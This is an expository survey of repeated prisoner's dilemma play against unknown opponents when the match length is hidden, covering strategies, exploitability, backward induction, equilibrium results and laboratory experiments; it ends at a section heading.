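# Repeated games against unknown opponents when the match length is hidden

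## Repeated games, unknown opponents and hidden lengths

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice over a series of rounds and can remember earlier rounds. Game theorists call the game played in each round the stage game. A match is one complete series of rounds between the same players. Repetition lets a player respond to what the other did in earlier rounds, and biologists and social scientists have long used this to explain how self-interested agents come to cooperate.

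Textbook treatments often assume that the players know how the other side reasons and when the match will end. In real matches, they may know neither. Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, started from the US spectrum auctions, where the law treats open communication between bidders as collusion, so bidders can negotiate only through their bids. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, describe sellers who let algorithms set their prices in an online marketplace. The sellers compete with one another and with the marketplace owner, who has far more data than any of them and whose aims they may not know. Bidders and sellers also may not know how many more times they will deal with each other.

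### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual stage game for studying cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, with the row player's listed first, are the ones the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his two computer tournaments of the 1980s. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament from the surviving code of its entries.

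| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so it earns more either way. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each would get 3 if both cooperated. Taking turns at defecting averages 2.5 each, which is also less than 3.

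A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. In a single round, the best response is always to defect. In a match, a strategy is a plan for what to do after every possible history, and the best response depends on how the opponent reacts.

The security value is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Here it is 1, because a player who cooperates with probability c earns 1 − c per round against an opponent who always defects, so the best guarantee comes from never cooperating. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham made this a minimum standard for learning algorithms: against any opponent, the average payoff should be no more than slightly below the security value. A strategy that meets this standard is called safe.

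### Five strategies

Five simple strategies are enough for most examples:

- **Always cooperate** and **always defect** do what their names say.
- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates until the opponent's first defection, then defects for ever.
- **Random play** cooperates with probability one half in every round.

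The next table gives the total that each strategy in the left-hand column scores over ten rounds against each opponent. Totals that involve random play are averages, rounded to one decimal place.

| | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs tit-for-tat | vs grim trigger | vs random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 30 |
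| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 21.8 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Random play | 40 | 5 | 24.3 | 12 | 22.5 |

No row is best in every column. Always defect is the best response to the three opponents that ignore the other player's moves, but a poor response to tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which react to them. Even the 30 points from cooperating throughout against those two is slightly below the maximum, because a player who knows that round ten is the last can cooperate nine times, defect at the end and score 32.

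The column for tit-for-tat also shows why hindsight misleads in a match. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, a player who treats the opponent's moves as fixed will calculate that defecting throughout would have earned 50, but it would have earned 14 because tit-for-tat would have defected from the second round on. The standard measure of regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best alternative from a stated set. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this measure for leaving out the opponent's reactions.

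### Kinds of unknown opponent

A player can count on little more than the security value against an opponent who might do anything. To do better, it has to assume something about which opponents are likely, and most of the literature uses some version of four opponent types.

An opponent with a *fixed rule* draws its move from the same distribution in every round, regardless of the past. Examples include always cooperating, always defecting and playing at random. A player only needs to estimate how often the opponent makes each move, and can experiment freely because its own moves don't affect what the opponent does next. Powers and Shoham proved their algorithm's guarantees for this class, which they call stationary opponents.

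*Rules with limited memory* never change, but they take the last few rounds into account. Tit-for-tat looks back one round. Grim trigger also needs only one round of memory. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) write it as defecting whenever either player defected in the last round, so once a grim-trigger player begins to defect, its own last move keeps it defecting. A player facing a rule with limited memory has, in effect, a single-agent planning problem. Its moves change the opponent's situation, and it looks for the most profitable sequence of moves. Some of these changes are irreversible, so DiGiovanni and Tewari's formal version of this class requires the opponent to play every move with at least some probability in every situation, which excludes strict grim trigger.

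*Learners* revise their rule as the match goes on. A follower learns and plays a best response to whatever the other side settles on. Littman and Stone note that a best-response player acts as though its own behaviour had no effect on its opponent. *Playing is believing*, by Chang and Kaelbling, classifies players by how much history they can use and how much history they believe the opponent uses. Many of the learning algorithms it reviewed had unlimited memory but assumed the opponent had none, so they used the recorded history only to find a single steady reply. DiGiovanni and Tewari also allow for followers with a standard of fairness, which settle into a best response only if it gives them at least a certain payoff.

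A *planner* knows how the other player learns and chooses its moves partly to influence what that player learns. The marketplace owner is one example. Planning can benefit both players. Chang and Kaelbling discuss Godfather, a strategy whose built-in reply to one type of learner earns both players more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than mutual defection would.

The types are easier to define than to tell apart during play. A player who expects to meet a follower may choose a rule that never changes, because the follower will adapt to it. To an opponent, that player looks the same as a program too simple to do anything else.

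### Kinds of hidden length

A match has a hidden length when the players are not told which round is the last. They may still know something about when it will end, and how much they know affects which strategies make sense.

With *known odds of ending*, the players know the continuation probability, which is the chance after a given round that another follows. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) distinguishes this case from matches of fixed length and from matches that never end. If the probability is p throughout, a match lasts 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, and the expected number of rounds still to come is the same after fifty rounds as after one. Axelrod announced such odds for his second tournament, a 0.00346 chance of ending at each move, but Knight and colleagues point out that he drew five lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair. The players did not know those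 lengths, so they could rely only on the announced odds.

*Known bounds only* means that the players know the shortest and longest possible match, say 7 and 15 rounds, but not how likely each length is. They therefore know from the start that round 15, if they reach it, will be the last.

With *no information*, players don't know even the bounds on the match length. This case is easily confused with the one where they know the bounds, as a test of language models shows. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described matches of 7 to 15 rounds with an upper limit that the players knew. In fact, every match lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number but nothing about the end. The first version also compared the models' play with constant defection, the prediction for a commonly known last round. The second version withdrew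 this comparison because sustained cooperation can be rational for players who know nothing about the end, if they think the match is likely enough to continue.

It may be hard to say how likely a match must be to continue for a strategy to be optimal, so one response is to look for strategies that do not need an exact figure. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, by Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, studies equilibria in which each player's strategy stays optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. A discount factor is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, and it enters the calculation in the same way as a continuation probability. A player using such a strategy must still believe that the match is likely enough to continue, but does not need to estimate the exact probability.

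Finally, *one side may know more than the other*. Suppose only one player knows a match will stop after ten rounds, and the other plays tit-for-tat. The informed player cooperates for nine rounds, defects in the tenth and ends with 32 points to the other's 27. If neither had known the length and both had cooperated throughout, each would have scored 30. The uninformed player loses little here because tit-for-tat exposes a player to only one unanswered defection at the end. The loss grows with the amount at stake in the last round, and an owner who can close a marketplace at will can choose which round is last.

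### Three meanings of "exploitable"

Exploiting an opponent means profiting from a weakness in its strategy or in how it learns. Researchers call a strategy exploitable if it has any of three quite different weaknesses, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The oldest sense is *losing to a worst-case opponent*, measured against the security value. Against a steady defector, a player who always cooperates gets 0 per round and one who plays randomly gets 0.5, when either could have had 1. Tit-for-tat does nearly as well as any strategy can, never ending a match more than one point below the guaranteed total. This is because, after the opening round, it earns 0 only directly after a round in which the opponent cooperated, and that earlier round paid it at least 3.

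A *bully* commits to a demand that favours itself and waits for the opponent to give in. DiGiovanni and Tewari illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or yield. In their version, both get 0.5 if both yield and nothing if both dare, while a player who dares against one who yields gets 1 and leaves the other 0.25. If one player dares in every round, a follower learns to yield and gets 0.25 per round from then on, though taking turns would have given each player 0.625 on average. Because 0.25 is also the follower's security value, the follower still meets the worst-case standard. Powers and Shoham's algorithm was also proved safe, but in their tests it always gave way to a bullying strategy in games like Chicken.

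Bullying works in the prisoner's dilemma too, but there the bully needs memory. A bully can alternate between cooperating and defecting, and switch to permanent defection if the follower ever defects. In a long match, the follower's best response is to cooperate every round. It then averages 1.5 per round, compared with 1 under permanent mutual defection, and the bully averages 4.

*Being led astray while learning* requires an opponent who changes course. Chang and Kaelbling demonstrated this in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Each player can secure an average of zero by choosing at random. Their program first played a decoy strategy. As the learner moved gradually towards the best reply to the decoy, the program switched at once to whatever beat that reply, and the learner again adjusted in small steps. The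 program gained about 0.08 per round by repeating this cycle. The learner's flaw was its assumption that the opponent was steady, which more play would not have corrected.

Collina and colleagues define this last weakness precisely. A learning algorithm is non-manipulable if, in the long run, an opponent earns no more by adapting its play over time than by committing to one fixed mixed action, meaning the same lottery over its moves in every round. The definition deliberately does not rule out bullying. Daring in every round of Chicken is a fixed action, so an algorithm can be non-manipulable and still let a bully earn 1 per round while it earns 0.25.

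### One match, two opponents

Suppose that a match runs for ten rounds and both players cooperate in all of them. The record fits an opponent who always cooperates. It fits grim trigger equally well, and the difference between the two is worth a great deal, as a player's total shows when it cooperates at first and then defects from some round to the end:

| Defects from | vs always cooperate | vs grim trigger |
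|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50 | 14 |
| Round 6 | 40 | 24 |
| Round 9 | 34 | 30 |
| Round 10 | 32 | 32 |
| Never | 30 | 30 |

A player who knows that round ten is the last can defect in that round and gain 2 points, whoever the opponent is. A player can also defect from the start, however long the match lasts, if they know that the opponent always cooperates. When both the match length and the opponent's strategy are hidden, the player can't rely on either of these reasons to defect.

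Suppose a player with N rounds left thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the opponent always cooperates and a 60 per cent chance that it plays grim trigger. Defecting from now on, rather than cooperating to the end, gains 2N points against the first opponent and 4 − 2N against the second. The expected gain is therefore 2.4 − 0.4N, which is positive if fewer than six rounds remain and negative if more do. If the player knows the continuation probability, the expected number of remaining rounds can replace N. That number is five when the probability is 0.8, so defecting gains points on average, but it rises to ten at 0.9, where defecting loses points. A player with no information about when the match will end has to guess both N and the opponent's strategy.

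Cooperating for longer does not reveal which opponent the player faces. The two make identical moves as long as the player cooperates, so the 40 per cent is unchanged after a hundred rounds of cooperation. Only a defection can tell them apart, and against grim trigger it ends cooperation for good. DiGiovanni and Tewari note that, for this reason, no algorithm can guarantee a best response to an opponent who may be either one.

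## How not knowing the last round changes cooperation

The effect of match length is easiest to see when the players have no doubts about each other. Suppose both want as many points as possible, both reason correctly, and each knows this about the other.

### When both players know the last round

Suppose both players also know the match will last exactly ten rounds. Neither can reward or punish the other after round ten, so both defect in that round. In round nine, each expects the other to defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating gains them nothing and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so each player ends the match with 10 points instead of the 30 each would have earned if both had cooperated throughout. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it applies equally to a match of a thousand rounds.

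Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, called the result disturbing, because people in experiments commonly cooperate for at least part of such a match. The problem remains under the weaker standard of Nash equilibrium, which only requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the other's. The game theorist Abraham Neyman noted in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that every Nash equilibrium of a match with a commonly known length leads to defection in all rounds. Otherwise, there would be a last round in which a player cooperates, and that player could gain at least 1 point by defecting there instead. The opponent could not punish this later, because every later round already gives the player only the security value of 1.

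Backward induction also requires players to know what the other knows. To defect in round ten, I need to know only that it is the last round. To defect in round nine, I need to know that you know this too, because otherwise you might still reward me in round ten. To defect in round eight, I need to know that you know that I know it. Each earlier round adds another level of knowledge about the other player's knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

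### How long the future has to be

Now suppose that the players don't know the last round but do know the odds. Against grim trigger, a player who defects after cooperating so far gains 5 − 3 = 2 points now and loses 3 − 1 = 2 points in every further round. Cooperating to the end is therefore at least as good as defecting now if

expected number of further rounds ≥ (5 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1.

Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, state the condition for any prisoner's dilemma in terms of the expected length of the whole match. With these payoffs, that length must be at least two rounds. If the continuation probability is always p, the expected number of rounds after the first is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p), which reaches 1, making two rounds in total, when p is 1/2.

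Tit-for-tat punishes defection more mildly, so sustaining cooperation requires a higher probability p of another round. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 now and 0 in the next round, when tit-for-tat copies the defection. After that, mutual cooperation resumes. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned 3 each time. Defecting once therefore gains 2 points now and loses 3 if there is a next round, so cooperating is at least as good only if 3p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 2/3.

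The next table gives the expected total for a whole match. The first two plans earn the same against grim trigger as against tit-for-tat. The third plan is to alternate between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat, starting with a defection.

| Continuation probability | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout | Alternate against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
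| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

At 0.6, cooperating is the best response to grim trigger but not to tit-for-tat.

If both players use grim trigger and the condition holds in every round, neither can gain by defecting first. But a player can't gain by cooperating with someone who always defects, however long the match is likely to be. Players may therefore fail to start cooperating even when they have good reason to. Mengel and colleagues describe a measure of this risk, which assumes that each player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting. With the payoffs used here and a continuation probability of 0.6, choosing grim trigger is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 50 per cent likely to choose it too, but at 0.8 a one-in-seven chance is enough.

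### Hidden lengths that still unravel

Suppose a match lasts between five and ten rounds, with each length equally likely, and this is common knowledge. At the start, the players expect 6.5 further rounds, and grim trigger requires only one, but cooperation still unravels. If the match reaches round ten, both players know it is the last round and defect. In round nine there is an even chance of a tenth round, but both will defect in it whatever they do now, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round one. The result is the same whatever the odds of each length, even if 99 matches in 100 run the full ten rounds.

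This happens only because both players reason backwards. Against a machine programmed to play grim trigger, the best plan for the same match is to cooperate for eight rounds. In round nine, defecting and cooperating both lead to an average of 5.5. Defecting at once earns 5 plus an even chance of 1 more, while cooperating and then defecting in round ten, if it comes, earns 3 plus an even chance of 5.

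Cooperation can unravel even when a match has no fixed maximum length. Suppose the chance of another round falls towards zero as the match goes on, without ever reaching zero. Cooperating lowers a player's score in the current round by at least 1 point, and a later round can give at most 4 points more than the security value. Once the expected number of further rounds drops below a quarter, no future reward can make up for that loss. Both players defect from that round on, and by backward induction they defect in all earlier rounds too.

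If the chance of continuing rises as a match goes on, the players never reach such a point. For example, a match might continue with probability 0.4 after round one and 0.9 after every later round. A new supplier who will probably leave after one order, but otherwise tends to stay for a long time, would fit this pattern. The expected number of further rounds is 0.4 × 10 = 4 in round one and nine in any later round. Two grim-trigger players can therefore sustain cooperation from the start, even though the match will probably end after round one. Tit-for-tat would not sustain cooperation in round one, because the expected punishment is only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, against an immediate gain of 2.

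### Knowing the length without common knowledge

Backward induction can fail even when players know a great deal about the match's length. Suppose that in a match of R rounds, one player receives the number R as a signal and the other receives R − 5, but neither knows which of the two they received. A player whose signal is 12 knows that the match will last 12 or 17 rounds. If it lasts 17, the opponent's signal is 17, so the opponent must consider that it could last 22. A player whose signal is 22 would have to consider 27, and so on. Each player knows a round by which the match must end, but no such round is common knowledge.

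Cooperation can then last until the second-to-last round. Suppose a player with the signal 12 has reached round 12 and thinks the match is equally likely to last 12 or 17 rounds. If it ends at 12, the opponent has the signal 7, has known the true length since round 7 ended, and will defect. Cooperating in round 12 then earns 1 point less than defecting. If the match continues to round 17, cooperating until round 16 and defecting at the end earns 20 points from round 12 on, while defecting from round 12 earns 10. Cooperating in round 12 therefore gains 4.5 points on average. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. The reasoning for cooperation fails if the players share knowledge of the largest possible signal, since a player who received it would know the last round.

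Neyman, in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), proved that a far smaller gap in common knowledge is enough. In the theorem, the number of rounds, T, is slightly uncertain, under three conditions:

- The players always know T to within K rounds in either direction.
- With probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual of order εT. Mutual knowledge of order one means that both know T, order two that both also know that both know it, and so on.
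- The deviation of T from its expected value is exponentially small.

In a match of about 1,000 rounds with an ε of 0.01, there is a 99 per cent chance that both players know the exact length and have about ten levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge. Ten levels rule out cooperation in roughly the last ten rounds, but backward induction to the first round would take about a thousand levels. Beyond the tenth level, the players have to allow for a chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs that ends with a player who is unsure of the last round. That remote possibility is enough to support cooperation in most of the match.

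Under the theorem, players can come close to any average payoffs that some mixture of outcomes produces, as long as each player gets at least the security value. They can do so in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where each strategy remains a best response even after an unexpected move, so neither player relies on a threat they would not carry out. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* had proved a similar result for Nash equilibria, with T known to within one round. An average of 4 for a bully and 1.5 for a follower also meets the theorem's requirements, so not knowing the last round can support these unequal payoffs as well as mutual cooperation.

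### Private deadlines

Neyman's conditions are hard to recognise in everyday life. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies a more familiar kind of uncertainty, in which two partners each privately know when they will have to leave. Neither can choose the date, and the match ends when the first partner leaves. In every round, each partner either works or shirks. Working lowers the worker's own payoff, say by 1, and raises the other partner's by more, say by 3. With these numbers, each partner earns 2 when both work and nothing when both shirk.

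If the two deadlines are independent, the partners can cooperate until the last round. A partner who knows that the next round will be their last still works now. The other partner will probably stay longer and expects cooperation to continue, so they will work next round if both work now. The departing partner can then shirk and collect the benefit of 3 without the cost of working. Salmi showed that this works if the chance of both partners staying for another round is at least 1/3, the ratio of that cost to the benefit. The threshold would be the same if the partners did not know their own deadlines.

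Cooperation is harder to sustain when the partners' deadlines are likely to coincide, for example because both depend on the same client. A partner with one round left after the current one then suspects that the other does too and will shirk next round regardless of what happens now. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threat to stop working after the first act of shirking no longer sustains cooperation once the chance of a shared deadline reaches one half.

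Salmi's main theorem gives an equilibrium with almost full cooperation whenever the partners are likely to stay long enough and the chance that they share a deadline is below 100 per cent. In this equilibrium, each partner starts to shirk with some probability as their own deadline approaches. A partner who keeps working at this stage is more likely to have a later deadline, so it is worthwhile for the other to keep working too. The number of rounds with random shirking has a fixed limit, so these rounds make up a very small share of a long match.

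The calculation is easiest to follow in a variant where the partners' firm will close on a certain date. Each has an 80 per cent chance of knowing the date, independently of the other. A partner who doesn't know it works in every round, unless someone has shirked. For a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, Salmi's equations give the following strategy for a partner who does know it, as long as nobody has shirked:

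| Rounds left after this one | Chance that an informed partner works | Informed partner's belief that the other is uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 0 | 0% | 60% |

With one round left, the informed partner loses 1 point by working but gains 3 points in the last round if the other partner is uninformed, which has probability one third. The expected gain equals the loss, so the informed partner can choose at random without doing worse. Both partners know the closing date in 64 per cent of cases, yet even then both are certain to work until only three rounds remain.

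In another variant, only one partner is leaving, and the other may have heard about it. The partner who stays has a reason to act as if they had heard nothing. Salmi concludes that an employer who has to announce an ending may do less harm to teamwork by telling each employee privately than by telling everyone together. The theorem applies only when the chance that the other partner will stay beyond one's own deadline remains above some fixed minimum. Cooperation could end early if the deadlines became more closely aligned over time or the partners gradually learned each other's dates.

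### When one side knows more in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. If they know all the payoffs, hiding the match length changes nothing, because each can guarantee the security value in every round. The length matters if both players have private information about the payoffs. Using that information can reveal it to the opponent, and whether this is worth doing depends on how many rounds are left.

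In some games of this kind that never end, the highest average one player can guarantee is less than the lowest average to which the opponent can hold that player, so the theory gives no single value for the game. Neyman's *The value of two-person zero-sum repeated games with incomplete information* (2012) proves that any number in this gap is the value of a long but finite match in which the players have different information about the length. Where the value falls in the gap can therefore depend entirely on what each player knows about the length. Neyman and Sorin's *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process* analyses the case where both players have the same uncertainty. It extends several earlier results in which the average value approaches the same limit as in matches of known length, as the matches become longer.

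### Doubt about the opponent

A small doubt about the opponent's type can also stop backward induction, even if both players know exactly when the match will end. Kreps and colleagues assumed a small chance that one player, Row, can play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise, Row can play any strategy and wants as many points as possible. The other player, Column, doesn't know which is true.

A Row player who is free to choose has a strong reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If Row defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, both players know that Row is free to choose. Backward induction then applies again, and each player gets 1 point in every remaining round. Row gains a few points once but loses the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the match. Column expects Row to behave like tit-for-tat, so Column has a reason to cooperate too.

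Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, but not on the match length. With the payoffs used here and a 10 per cent chance of tit-for-tat, a free Row imitates it with certainty whenever more than 62 rounds remain. In a match of 1,000 rounds, that covers the first 938 rounds, and possibly more because the bound is not tight.

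As with the match length, cooperation depends on whether Row's freedom to choose is common knowledge. Suppose Column knows that Row is free to choose, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to mislead Column, and Column has a reason to act misled because both earn more that way. Kreps and colleagues extend this argument to further levels of knowledge.

The kind of doubt also matters. If Column only suspects that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, and Row has no doubts about Column, both defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation is possible but not certain. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the tit-for-tat version in an experiment and concluded that it predicts behaviour well.

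### Do people cooperate more when the end is hidden?

Experiments can only approximate these conditions. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, cite the objection that participants know no experimenter can continue a game forever. Backward induction therefore applies in principle, even when a random draw decides whether there is another round.

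Normann and Wallace compared four rules for ending a match by having 80 students play a prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, with ten pairs for each rule. Each player earned 800 if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 1,000 and the cooperator 50.

| What participants knew about the length | Cooperation in the first 22 rounds |
|---|---|
| Exactly 22 rounds | 41.8% |
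| At least 22 rounds, no further information | 51.1% |
| At least 22 rounds, then a 1/6 chance of each further round | 60.0% |
| At least 22 rounds, then a 5/6 chance of each further round | 61.3% |

Rational players can sustain cooperation with these payoffs only if the continuation probability is above 4/13, or about 0.31. In theory, a 5/6 chance of continuing should therefore have led to more cooperation than a 1/6 chance, but the rates were almost the same. None of the differences between the four rules was statistically significant. However, when players knew when the match would end, cooperation dropped significantly over the last three rounds.

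This is weak evidence that the ending rule makes no difference. With only ten pairs per rule, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, especially as pairs under the same rule behaved very differently. Among pairs who knew the match would last 22 rounds, one cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in only one. Each pair also played only one match, so participants could not learn from an earlier ending. In *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation* (2011), Normann and Wallace suggested that people may need to play several matches before backward induction has much effect. They also reported that cooperation increased with the expected length of the match.

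Other experiments support this explanation. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people who know the length learn to cooperate conditionally in early rounds and defect in later ones. With experience they start to defect earlier, but cooperation can take a long time to unravel. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared random endings with fixed lengths in larger sessions where participants could learn, and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* describes a similar pattern in trust experiments, where behaviour was similar at first under fixed and random endings, but trust was lower in later rounds when the end was fixed.

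Longer matches do not always lead to more cooperation. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of discounting future rounds in the laboratory. Even at the same discount rate, participants defected more and used grim trigger less when they expected the interaction to last longer.

Experimenters have also tried the signals R and R − 5 with real players. Many players cooperated beyond the round given by their own signal, although they knew the match might end there. This fits the equilibrium with cooperation, but defecting throughout is also an equilibrium, so no one could have predicted from the theory alone which one people would choose.

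### How people judge the odds of another round

Even when the experimenter announces the continuation probability, people don't rely on it alone. Mengel and colleagues analysed 103 sessions from earlier experiments, in which participants played a series of matches with different partners. Everyone in a session had the same match lengths, but these varied by chance between sessions with the same continuation probability.

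Cooperation depended on whether a session's early matches happened to be long. The researchers counted them as long if more than two thirds of the matches in the session's first third lasted at least the theoretical median length. In later matches, participants whose early matches had been long cooperated in 46 per cent of first rounds, compared with 32 per cent for the others. The difference was still about 10 percentage points after the researchers controlled for the continuation probability and the payoffs. Matches in the first third of a session influenced cooperation in the final third at least as much as more recent matches did.

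The lengths of matches in the final third did not predict cooperation in the first third, so it is unlikely that the sessions with long early matches just had more cooperative participants. Mengel and colleagues also fitted a model in which people learn how well each strategy pays, partly from the actual length of past matches and partly from the expected length. The best estimate gave the actual length a weight of 43 per cent, while a rational player who trusted the announced odds would have given it no weight.

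Bigoni and colleagues found more cooperation in short matches of fixed length than in short matches with a random end. But in their sessions with random endings, 81 per cent of the early matches were shorter than the theoretical median. Mengel and colleagues ran new sessions, some with the original lengths and others with short matches replaced by long ones and long matches by short ones. They concluded that chance differences in match length can change both the size and the direction of the effects that researchers report.

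In all these experiments, participants also had to guess what the other player would do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) removed that uncertainty by telling 100 students that their opponent was a computer program playing grim trigger and showing them its next move before every choice. Each student played 24 matches, four at each of six continuation probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7. Mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points and mutual defection 30, while defecting against a cooperator earned 120. Against grim trigger, these payoffs give a threshold of 1/2, the same as in Axelrod's version. Against tit-for-tat, the threshold would have been 0.75, requiring longer matches.

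The best plan was to cooperate throughout the eight matches in which the probability of another round was 0.67 or 0.7, and to defect throughout the other sixteen. In the first round, 9.5 per cent of the students cooperated when the probability was 0.1, and 76 per cent when it was 0.7. But only two of the 100 students followed the best plan in every match. On average, the students cooperated too often at the start of matches likely to be short, and stopped cooperating too early in matches likely to be long.

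Just over half of the students cooperated at least once after defecting, which was a mistake regardless of the match's length because the program would never cooperate again in that match. Others cooperated at first and then defected for the rest of the match. Duffy and colleagues suggest that many of these students were trying to defect in the last round, which they call sniping. Someone who knew the length of every match in advance could have earned 4,680 points by sniping, compared with 4,050 for the best plan without that knowledge. But the continuation probability stayed the same throughout a match, so for students who didn't know the length, if cooperating was right in round one, it was still right in every later round. Students who did better on a test of reflective thinking earned more and were less likely to cooperate after defecting, but they were also more likely to snipe.

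## Working out the opponent's strategy, and what a test costs

The students who played against grim trigger knew which program they faced. A player who doesn't know this has to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves.

### Updating on each move

To identify the opponent's strategy, the player starts with a list of candidate strategies and a prior, which is the probability the player gives each candidate before the match. After every round, the player updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the chance that the candidate would have made the opponent's latest move and then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. That chance can depend on the player's own earlier moves, because candidates such as tit-for-tat react to them.

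Suppose the prior is 50 per cent for random play, 20 per cent for always cooperate and 30 per cent for grim trigger, and that both sides keep cooperating:

| Rounds of mutual cooperation | Random play | Always cooperate | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 38.8% | 58.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40.0% | 59.9% |

Ten rounds almost rule out random play. The probabilities of the other two candidates stay in their original ratio of two to three, because only a defection can distinguish them.

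### The price of one defection

The earlier calculation for a 40 per cent chance of always cooperate extends to any probability. Suppose the opponent always cooperates with probability p and otherwise plays grim trigger, and the player expects N further rounds after the current one. Once the player has defected, defecting again is the best response to either opponent, so there are two plans to compare:

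| | vs always cooperate | vs grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 3 + 3N | 3 + 3N |
| Defect now and in every later round | 5 + 5N | 5 + N |

Testing gains 2N + 2 points against the first opponent and loses 2N − 2 against the second. It pays on average if

p(2N + 2) > (1 − p)(2N − 2), which simplifies to p > 1/2 − 1/(2N).

For N = 9, the threshold is about 0.44. The defection reveals which opponent the player faces, but the player can't use this information because it will keep defecting in either case, so the test is effectively a bet on p.

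If the continuation probability is constant, N is the same in every round. Mutual cooperation also leaves p unchanged, so waiting doesn't improve the bet, and any test worth making is worth making in round one.

A player who knows which round is last can instead wait and take 2 extra points in that round. In the earlier ten-round example, waiting earns 32 points against either opponent, while testing at once earns 50 or 14, depending on the opponent, so testing early is better only if p is above one half. This threshold is the same for a match of any length.

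When the length is hidden, any round might be followed by another, so the player can collect those 2 points only by putting all the later rounds at risk. The 2 points account for the 1/(2N) in the formula, so hiding the length makes a player slightly more willing to test. For example, a player who estimates p at 0.47 and expects nine further rounds gains 0.9 points on average by testing now, but would do better to wait if they knew that exactly nine remained, because they could collect the 2 points in the last round without risking any later ones.

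### Tests that can be undone

The player risks much less if the suspected alternative is tit-for-tat. The player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while watching the reply, then keep cooperating if the opponent retaliated or defect from then on if it did not. At a continuation probability of 0.9, this loses an average of 0.7 points against tit-for-tat, because the player gains 2 points now but has a 90 per cent chance of losing 3 in the next round. Against an opponent who always cooperates, it gains an average of 18.2. The test therefore raises the player's expected score if the chance of facing such an opponent is above 3.7 per cent.

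| Continuation probability | Expected further rounds | Chance of "always cooperate" needed if the alternative is grim trigger | Chance needed if the alternative is tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% | 3.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 44% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 47% | 2.2% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.5% | 0.5% |

In long matches, a player needs more confidence to risk provoking grim trigger, because the player has more cooperation to lose. Against tit-for-tat, the loss stays below 1 point, while the possible gain grows with the length of the match.

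These figures assume that the opponent follows its rule whatever the reason for the defection. In *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012) warn that an opponent may mistake an exploratory move for a deliberate one and react accordingly. They add that exploring is especially harmful in a finite match, where a player can't recover a lost chance to score.

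### No guarantee against both

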